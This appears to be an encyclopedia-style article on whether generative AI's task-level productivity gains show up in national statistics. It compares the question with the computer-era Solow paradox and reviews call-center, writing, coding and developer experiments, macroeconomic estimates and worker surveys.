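# Early generative AI productivity studies and the claim of a new Solow paradox

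## The computer productivity paradox and how productivity is measured

The new Solow paradox is the claim that people use generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) widely and profitably in particular tasks, but national productivity figures show no gain from it. The name refers to Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who made a similar observation about computers in 1987. In 2023, two studies found that generative AI made call-center agents and professional writers markedly more productive, and through 2024 and 2025 commentators asked why national statistics showed so little effect. The obvious precedent is computers. Productivity growth stayed weak for more than two decades while they spread, revived in the mid-1990s, and faded again about ten years later.

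### Two measures of productivity

Productivity is output divided by input. Labor productivity, the version most often in the news, is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Suppose a bakery makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours one year and 1,071 loaves in 102 hours the next. Output per hour rises from 10 loaves to 10.5, so labor productivity grows by 5 percent.

The bakery might have bought a better oven, hired more experienced bakers, or found a smarter way to run the shift, and the 5 percent figure is the same in each case. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the last of these. It is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. Economists calculate it by growth accounting, a method that Solow himself pioneered in the 1950s:

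growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labor's share of income × growth in labor quality) + TFP growth

"Labor quality" here means the education and experience of the workforce. The method weights inputs by their income shares because it assumes that each input earns what it adds to output. In a hypothetical economy, output and capital each grow by 4 percent in a year and hours by 1 percent, so output per hour and capital per hour both rise by about 3 percent. Better education makes the average hour of work 0.5 percent more effective, and capital receives 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent. Extra capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth in output per hour (0.4 × 3) and better-qualified labor for 0.3 points (0.6 × 0.5). The remaining 1.5 points are TFP growth.

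Economists calculate TFP as a remainder rather than observing it directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025), any error in measuring capital or labor therefore becomes an error in TFP, which also includes influences other than technology, such as economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. The distinction between TFP and output per hour matters whenever a new technology comes as equipment, because a company that buys more computers can raise its output per hour through added capital alone, with no change in TFP.

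### Solow's remark and the slowdown behind it

The famous sentence "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" comes from *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987), a review in the *New York Times Book Review* of July 12, 1987. The book under review, *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, argued that the United States could not live on services and that its industry had failed to exploit a revolution in "programmable automation". Solow liked parts of the book but thought Cohen and Zysman were evasive in announcing a revolution and then declaring that they had no need to show a break in productivity growth. He thought that they, like everyone else, were embarrassed that a drastic change in working life had coincided with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan. He offered no theory in the review of why this had happened.

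The slowdown was real and lasted more than two decades. In figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in the late 1990s, output per hour in private business grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 1973 to 1997, and the rate hardly varied between the 1970s, the 1980s and the 1990s. Later revisions raised that average slightly. The revised official series, split by the formula above, is as follows (percent a year; columns may not add due to rounding).

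| | 1948–60 | 1960–73 | 1973–81 | 1981–97 | 1997–2005 | 2005–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From TFP | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| From capital per hour | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| From labor quality | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Output per hour (total) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The slowdown in labor productivity growth after 1973 came entirely from slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Businesses kept increasing capital per hour worked at about the same pace as before.

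The debate often merged the question of why productivity growth fell in the early 1970s, well before personal computers reached most offices, with the question of why computers failed to raise it again once they arrived. Answering the second question does not necessarily answer the first.

### Why computers did not show up

The simplest answer was that computers made up too little of the economy to noticeably affect overall growth. Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, calculated that if the country's stock of information technology, worth about 10 percent of gross national product, earned a 20 percent return, it raised national output by 2 percent. But businesses had taken some thirty years to build up that stock, so it added roughly 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. Doubling the return would have raised this to only about 0.1 points, far too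 little to detect in a five-trillion-dollar economy subject to recessions and oil shocks. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, listed the same answer first among common explanations, saying that computers were not "everywhere" in any meaningful economic sense.

In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) granted that the arithmetic might be valid but objected that it leaves the collapse of TFP unexplained. By one long-run estimate, TFP growth fell from about 1.4 percent a year in 1929–66 to 0.04 percent in 1966–89. This objection concerns the slowdown more than computers. His stronger objection is that the calculation assumes computers benefit only the firms that own them, at an ordinary rate of return. It would be odd if such a celebrated technology had brought no wider benefits.

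Another explanation was that the statistics missed real gains. To turn sales in dollars into real output, statisticians divide by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in a product, they count extra output as inflation. Services are especially hard to measure. Brynjolfsson gives the example of cash machines, which customers value but which can lower a bank's measured productivity if they lead people to write fewer checks. For some services, official statisticians assumed that output moved in proportion to labor, so measured productivity could not grow. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon's corrections to the figures for finance, insurance and real estate added 2.3 percent a year to productivity in those industries between 1973 and 1987. Brynjolfsson suspected that mismeasurement might explain most of the gap between what people expected of computers and what the data showed.

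Measurement error explains much less of the slowdown. An error that was equally large before and after 1973 would lower measured growth in both periods without changing the difference between them. To contribute to the slowdown, the error must have grown, and David considered two ways this could have happened. The first was a shift toward activities whose output is hard to measure, such as construction, trade, finance and other services. Their share of private output rose from about 50 percent in 1947–69 to about 60 percent in 1969–90, but this took only 0.13 percentage points off measured productivity growth, less than 12 percent of the slowdown. David thought the second, faster product turnover, was more promising. Statistical agencies tend to add new products to their price indexes late, after the steepest price declines, and by a rough calculation the share of new products on supermarket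 shelves rose from 9 percent to 46 percent between 1975 and 1992. The statistics probably did miss some of what computers did in those years, such as making it cheaper to offer more varieties.

Perhaps, though, there was little to measure, because some of the gains only moved profit between firms. A company that uses computers to target its advertising may raise its profits by taking customers from a rival, without increasing total output. If this were the main explanation, firms that invested heavily in computers should have done well, but there was little early evidence that they had. In a study reviewed by Brynjolfsson, Gary Loveman examined 60 business units and estimated that information technology had contributed approximately nothing to output over five years. Brynjolfsson warned that the data were unreliable, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that computer users were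 gaining at their competitors' expense.

It fits better with another explanation, mismanagement. The Morgan Stanley economist Stephen Roach calculated that between the mid-1970s and 1986, output per production worker rose by 16.9 percent, while output per information worker fell by 6.6 percent, even though information workers had most of the computers. Brynjolfsson's reply shows how easily such ratios can mislead. If delivery-planning software allows a firm to replace two truck drivers with one clerk, the firm becomes more productive, but its output per office worker falls.

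### The electric motor

The most enduring explanation is that reorganization takes decades. David argued this in a 1989 working paper and again in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by comparing the adoption of computers with the electrification of American factories.

A factory of the 1880s typically drew its power from one steam engine or waterwheel. It turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines, so the machines had to stand along the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how manufacturers moved from this arrangement to electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor changed little else about the factory. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then lay out new buildings around the flow of work.

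American factories electrified slowly. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors supplied well under half of one percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. The electrified share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and it did not pass 50 percent until the 1920s. Productivity growth rose sharply in that decade. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put TFP growth in American manufacturing at more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades below 1 percent.

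In David's view, the computer was still early on the same path when Solow wrote. Using estimates by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, David calculated that computers provided 0.56 percent of the services businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. Computer use in the late 1980s was therefore roughly where factory electrification had been at the start of the twentieth century. Electricity and the computer are both general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. David argued that such technologies deliver their productivity gains only after firms have changed their buildings, skills and organization to suit them. Economists later formalized a related idea as the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips while firms invest in these changes and rises afterwards.

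Plant-level evidence supports at least part of this account of electrification. *Gains from factory electrification*, a later study of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926, found that plants that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not, and that adoption was delayed until electricity transmission and financial markets improved.

The comparison is a weaker guide to timing. The real price of electric power fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, whereas the price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, so there was little reason to expect the two transitions to take equally long. Years of disappointing figures would also look the same whether the payoff was delayed or never coming, and David acknowledged that a payoff was not guaranteed.

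### The revival and its end

From the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, output per hour in American nonfarm business grew by about 2¾ percent a year, nearly double the average of the previous quarter century. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, asked how much of this was due to information technology.

Oliner and Sichel used the growth accounting set out above, treating computer hardware, software and communication equipment as separate kinds of capital. Each kind needs an income share, but no one records how much income computers generate, so they worked out what a computer would have to earn to be worth owning. For a personal computer in 1997, they added a normal return of about 4 percent, depreciation of about 30 percent and a fall in market price of 34 percent, which meant it had to earn 68 percent of its value that year. Multiplying a rate like this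 by the value of all computers and dividing by total income gives their share.

By this calculation, hardware contributed about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth from 1974 to 1995. Real business investment in computers then more than quadrupled within a few years. Oliner and Sichel estimated that using information technology and producing computers more efficiently accounted for about two-thirds of the one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a growing consensus that falling technology prices were the key to the surge.

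In 1994 Oliner and Sichel had used essentially the same framework and concluded that there was no puzzle, only unrealistic expectations. Their method gave a small estimate when the stock of computers was small and a large one once the stock had grown much larger, which is good evidence for the first explanation of the paradox. It is weaker evidence about causes, because they credited computers with what the machines must have earned if businesses were investing sensibly, and did not compare firms that had computers with similar firms that lacked them. Oliner and Sichel described the framework as a superficial explanation of growth, since it takes the underlying technical improvements as given.

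The productivity revival continued through the recession of 2001. Output per hour grew by 4.3 percent in 2002, but its growth had slowed to 1.1 percent by 2006. Over 2005–18, growth averaged less than half the rate of 1997–2005. Slower TFP growth accounts for about two-thirds of the decline, which economists have not fully explained. A single year of strong growth can also be misleading. In 2009, output per hour rose by 3.6 percent while output fell, because businesses cut hours even faster.

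### The claim about AI

Applied to generative AI, the paradox consists of three premises:

1. AI raises productivity in particular tasks.
2. People and businesses use it widely.
3. National productivity figures do not show the gain.

Someone can accept one of the three premises and doubt another. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service saw some evidence for the first but judged that AI use at work was probably not yet widespread enough to boost productivity immediately. All three can be true together if the tasks in question are a small enough part of the economy, just as computers were a small part of the capital stock in 1987.

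## What the 2023 studies measured

The call-center and writing studies came out within two months of each other in 2023. The call-center study followed customer support agents through months of ordinary work, while the writing study timed professionals on short assignments. Commentators usually cite the results together, although the studies measured very different things.

### A call center with suggested replies

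*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a large company that sells business software to small firms in the United States and answers their technical questions by chat. The company gave its support agents an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The assistant suggested replies during chats and linked to relevant technical documents. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of top-performing agents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, and they followed 38 percent of them on average.

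After a small pilot, the company introduced the assistant mainly in the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Two people ran the training sessions, and the budget capped the number of users, so colleagues on the same team often gained access in different months. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom had the assistant at some point.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured productivity as the number of chats an agent successfully resolved per hour. Agents who never received the assistant averaged 1.7, while those who did averaged 2.0 beforehand and 2.5 afterwards. The difference between 2.5 and 1.7 includes the lead that the second group already had, and even the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 includes whatever those agents would have learned anyway from a few more months on the job. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change among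 people who received a tool with the change over the same period among people who had not received it. Controlling only for the month and the agents' location, they estimated a gain of 0.47 chats per hour on a base of 1.97, or 24 percent. When they also controlled for lasting differences between agents and for time in the job, the estimate fell to 0.30 chats, or 15 percent.

Chats became 8.5 percent shorter, from a base of 43 minutes, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed. Managers decided who got the assistant first and may have favored their best agents. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used the date the assistant first reached an agent's team, the estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 chats per hour, so favoritism probably does not explain the result.

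Many articles give the gain as 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices. Those figures come from the April 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which covered 5,179 agents. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 covers the same rollout, but with a slightly revised sample and re-estimated effects. It reports gains of 15 percent on average and 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced agents.

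The effect varied widely with agents' earlier performance. Agents in the bottom fifth resolved 36 percent more chats per hour, while those in the top fifth showed no significant change and solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who therefore had little to gain from its suggestions.

The researchers also looked at periods when the software crashed for signs that agents had learned from the assistant. During these crashes, agents who had been using it finished chats roughly 15 to 25 percent faster than before they got it. The effect grew with months of use and appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. Crashes were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

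Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that the results apply to one tool used in one occupation at one firm, where agents supported a fairly stable product. They had no data on wages or on the firm's total demand for labor, so they could not tell whether the firm would eventually employ fewer agents or answer more questions.

The agents' location also matters for the supposed paradox, because some 89 percent worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines. People later looked for the effects in American labor productivity statistics, which count hours worked in the United States and so excluded most of the hours behind this result. A gain in Manila could affect those statistics only indirectly, for example by reducing what companies paid for outsourced services.

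### Writing against the clock

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran an online experiment in January and February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. They recruited college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, and gave each person two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, a random half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were allowed to use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for a tool.

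Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 depending on the quality of their work. Three experienced professionals from the same occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. The version that *Science* published in July 2023 covers 453 people. In it, Noy and Zhang report that access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. If anything, these figures understate the effect of using the tool, because a fifth of the people offered ChatGPT did not use it and some of the comparison group did.

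The working paper, based on 444 people, reports that the task took an average of 27 minutes without access to ChatGPT and 17 minutes with it. In a much-quoted figure, it also reports that about 68 percent of those with access said they had submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited. In the published version, that share is only 33 percent, and another 53 percent reported some editing. Even so, ChatGPT did most of the writing in this experiment, since those who edited spent about three minutes editing, and participants who used ChatGPT received no higher grades than its raw output did.

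The gap between writers narrowed with ChatGPT. People who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, but the correlation between the grades in the working paper fell from 0.49 without ChatGPT to 0.25 with it, because weaker writers improved most. Stronger writers kept their grades and finished sooner.

To compare these results with the call-center study, time saved has to become output per hour. If a tool cuts the time for a task by a share *s*, then

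growth in output per hour = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

A 40 percent time saving raises output per hour by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67 percent. A writer who used to need an hour for each text now needs 36 minutes, and can finish ten texts in six hours instead of six. By the same formula, the call-center gain of 15 percent equals a time saving of 13 percent. The gap between the studies is therefore wider than the gap between the usual figures of 40 and 15 percent. This affects anyone who builds a national estimate on them, as the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu later did. The conversion assumes that people spend the time they save on more of the same work.

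Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs than in their experiment. Their tasks suited ChatGPT because they fit in a short prompt, required no knowledge of a particular workplace and did not need fact-checking. The experiment could measure only direct effects on individuals, not effects on wages or employment. Two weeks after the experiment, 33 percent of participants who had been given access to ChatGPT were using it at work, compared with 18 percent of the others. Those not using it mostly said that it lacked the specific knowledge their writing required.

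### Programmers and consultants

The largest early gain was in programming. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server in JavaScript. A randomly chosen group could use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 56 percent. By the formula above, output per hour rose by 126 percent.

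The sample was small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the time saving was wide, from 21 to 89 percent. Programmers earned more for finishing quickly, and their code only had to pass twelve automatic tests. Peng and colleagues did not otherwise examine its quality. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reported more mixed results from a randomized experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4. On a set of tasks about developing and launching a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong, in which consultants had to check a spreadsheet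 against interview notes. Without AI, 84.5 percent reached the correct answer, compared with 60 percent and 71 percent in the two groups with GPT-4. The average effect across many kinds of work therefore depends on how often people use the tool where it fails, which neither the writing experiment nor the coding experiment could measure.

### Later tests of the same claims

The closest check on the call-center result is an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, reported by Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI in Action*. It ran in January and February 2024 with 5,940 customer service agents who had less than a year in the job. The company randomly gave about half of them an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. These agents identified problems 8.2 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter. Customers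 gave slightly better ratings and were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days.

The design of the tool explains much of the difference from the 15 percent gain at the American company. Alibaba's assistant worked only in the opening stage of a chat, and agents used it in about a fifth of their chats. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute conversation, so even a large speedup there could not save much time overall. Ni and colleagues also found that weaker agents gained most, as in the earlier study, while the top fifth received lower ratings and had more customers return with the same problem. Agents typically handled two or three chats at once, and the assistant seems to have disrupted how the best agents divided their attention.

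Other experiments had mixed results on whether AI narrows gaps between workers. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, and access to an AI assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that people studying a technical subject gained more from AI if they were better at questioning it and checking its answers. Those with little of that skill gained little or did worse. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of this research, describes a five-month experiment in which Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 adviser. On average, revenue and profits did not change significantly, but businesses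 that were already doing well improved by roughly 15 percent and weaker ones did 8 to 10 percent worse.

Studies have not consistently found that workers learn from AI, either. When Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away, most of the education gap returned. Imas also reports an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with AI help scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it, and were not significantly faster. The support agents may have kept some of their gains because they had months of practice with live customers.

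### Experienced developers who slowed down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) contradicted the early coding result more directly. It reports a trial run at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

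The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. This is a serious problem for estimates that rely on people's own reports of how much time AI saves them, including those from surveys of the wider workforce.

Becker and colleagues traced the slowdown partly to the setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, the developers knew them well, and much of the relevant knowledge was not written down where the AI could use it. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its code. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing, and thought AI could still bring large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

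They also criticized earlier research. The web server in the Copilot experiment was a standard exercise, probably similar to much of the code in the model's training data. Studies in real companies often count pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. One of these, summarized by Imas, covered nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, and those with an AI tool completed 26 percent more pull requests. But developers can split the same work into more pull requests, so a higher count does not prove they did more. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI.

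In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. It published the results the following February (METR 2026). The last column below converts time to output per hour.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
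| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

Both later estimates are compatible with no effect, but they probably understate the gains. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

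An outside reanalysis supports the concern about missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent across the whole sample and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, which were the tasks they were most likely to withhold.

### Evidence on newer tools

The models in the 2023 studies are long out of date. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could draft a reply or a page of text. Programmers now hand whole tasks to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on their own. These tools are also harder to test by experiment, because METR had trouble finding people willing to work without them, so much of the 2026 evidence comes from surveys and activity records.

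In a survey of technical workers that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains were this large. Its staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined.

Epoch AI, a research group, looked instead at accepted changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. That is hard to explain without a large speedup on those days, though the estimates come from AI and the project belongs to a company that builds these tools.

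Records from ordinary companies show more code and more trouble getting it into use. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that the analytics firm Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers and found that individual gains persisted into May 2026. Over the same period, code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. The publisher O'Reilly reports similar figures from CircleCI, whose software automatically builds and tests code. Activity across 28 million of its automated runs rose by 59 percent, but the median team's activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code that receives finished changes, fell by 7 percent. Neither company compared teams that had AI with similar teams that lacked it, so AI may not be responsible for all of the increase in code or all of the problems that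 came with it.

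## How a faster task becomes national productivity, or does not

Customer support and programming are small parts of any economy, so even a large gain in one of them may barely change the national figure. To get from a task to a country, economists mostly use Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. For small efficiency gains, it comes down to one multiplication:

rise in economy-wide TFP ≈ cost saving in the affected tasks × those tasks' share of the economy

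If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 15 percent, and those tasks make up 5 percent of the economy, TFP rises by 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75 percent in total. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small to detect in the annual statistics. In a $100 billion economy, tasks that used to cost $5 billion would now cost $4.25 billion. The theorem assumes that the labor and equipment no longer needed for them make $750 million worth of something else.

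### One formula, two estimates

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) used the theorem to estimate how much AI would add to TFP over ten years. He started from an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that tasks worth about 20 percent of GDP are exposed to AI, meaning that language models could significantly cut the time they take. Some exposed tasks are not worth automating, because the system would cost more than the labor it saves. To account for this, Acemoglu used an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues, from a study of computer vision, that automation would pay in 23 percent of suitable tasks at current costs. Multiplying the two shares gives tasks worth about 4.6 percent of GDP.

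He estimated the saving on each task by averaging the 14 percent gain in the call center and the 40 percent time saving in the writing experiment, which gives 27 percent. This saving applies only to labor, which makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. The TFP gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent over ten years.

Averaging a gain in output per hour with a time saving mixes units, but the error makes little difference here. Converting the call-center gain to a time saving of 12 percent gives an average of 26 percent.

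Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula and changed the inputs. They put the exposed share at 60 percent, following Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require instead of individual tasks. They also objected that Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for the share of suitable tasks in which automation would pay holds only if AI gets no cheaper for a decade. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that rate the share would reach about half within ten years. They added the Copilot experiment, with its 56 percent time saving, and used a later, higher figure of 25 percent for the call center. These two changes raised the average saving to 40 percent.

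The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, allows a direct comparison.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of these where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labor | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
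| TFP gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

Using the larger exposed share alone would have raised Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66 percent to 2.0 percent. Also using the larger profitable share raises it to 4.3 percent, and then adding the larger saving raises it to 6.4 percent. The labor share accounts for the rest of the gap. Most of the gap therefore comes from assumptions about how much work AI will affect, which the 2023 experiments did not measure.

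Aghion and Bunel's higher inputs are also uncertain. They treat 60 percent of tasks as 60 percent of GDP, and their 50 percent figure is still based on computer vision. They got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by combining the lowest and then the highest inputs they found in the literature. Later work has widened that range. The MIT Stone Center also lists three scenarios to 2030 by Anton Korinek and colleagues (2026), which use a similar formula and give 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year. In the highest scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, spreads to 60 percent of the cases where it could help, and cuts the cost by more than half in each.

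The formula covers only existing tasks done more cheaply. It leaves out new products and AI that speeds up research, which could raise growth permanently. Because Aghion and Bunel left research out, they thought their estimate might be a lower bound, though they warned that weak competition among AI suppliers could hold growth back. The theorem is also an approximation for small changes. Once a task becomes very cheap, it accounts for little spending, so further savings on it matter less than savings on work AI has not yet sped up.

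As a cross-check, Aghion and Bunel used earlier technology booms to estimate AI's effect on labor productivity growth. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year if it matched Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched the American computer boom. Both estimates assume that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is the point in dispute.

### Hours saved so far

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In November 2024, they asked people who had used generative AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), published by the St. Louis Fed, reports that users saved an average of 5.4 percent of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including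 those who did not use AI, the saving was 1.4 percent. The economists used wage data and a standard model of production to convert this into a productivity gain of about 1.1 percent across the workforce.

This is already more than Acemoglu's total for ten years. Some of the difference may be exaggeration, of the kind METR found among developers, but Acemoglu's adoption figure also looks low now. He estimated that AI would affect 4.6 percent of the economy after a decade. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers were using generative AI in 6.3 percent of all work hours by the second quarter of 2026, although hours and shares of GDP are different measures.

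The survey team later changed the order of its questions and revised the 2024 results. The revised figures show time savings growing from 1.6 percent of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that the team equated 1.6 percent of hours with a 1.3 percent productivity gain. At the same ratio, 2.2 percent of hours would mean a gain of about 1.8 percent. These figures are levels, and only the yearly increase counts as growth. An increase from 1.3 to 1.8 percent in a little over a year and a half adds about 0.3 points a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations.

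AI use could still deepen considerably. For Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the same team asked nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026 which of their main tasks they did with AI. For more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do them use AI, but that share exceeds half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks. The survey also casts doubt on exposure ratings like those in the two estimates. Ratings predicted that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8 percent do, probably because they handle sensitive records. In some other jobs, such as special education teaching, use is about double the prediction.

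### Where the saved time goes

An hour saved raises labor productivity only if the worker produces more or the employer pays for fewer hours. Take an employee who used to write ten reports in a 40-hour week and can now write them in 38 with AI. If the employee spends the other two hours chatting with colleagues, the employer still records ten reports and 40 hours, and measured productivity does not change. If the employee spends them checking the AI's work for mistakes, the AI saved no time. If the employee spends them on extra tasks, the effect depends on what those tasks are worth to a customer.

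Employers may not know how much time their staff are saving, as Bick points out in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025). He expects firms to notice eventually and demand more output. The survey can also miss gains, because when a firm fully automates a task and lays off the people who did it, no user is left to report the time saved.

The best evidence on what happens after a task gets faster comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 occupations where AI chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and used difference-in-differences to compare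 chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The estimated effects of chatbots on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The same held for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users earned more than comparable non-users, by about 9 percent where employers encouraged chatbots and 4 percent where they did not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The study first circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The March 2026 version has the same main result and places more emphasis on how work is changing.

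Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure output, because their financial data on firms stopped in 2022, although news coverage often treats their study as proof that chatbots do not raise productivity. A worker who produced 5 percent more for the same salary in the same hours would look the same in their data as one who produced no more. The records also end in December 2024, before most programmers had tools that could carry out whole tasks. The study does show that by then workers had received little of any gain as higher pay or shorter hours.

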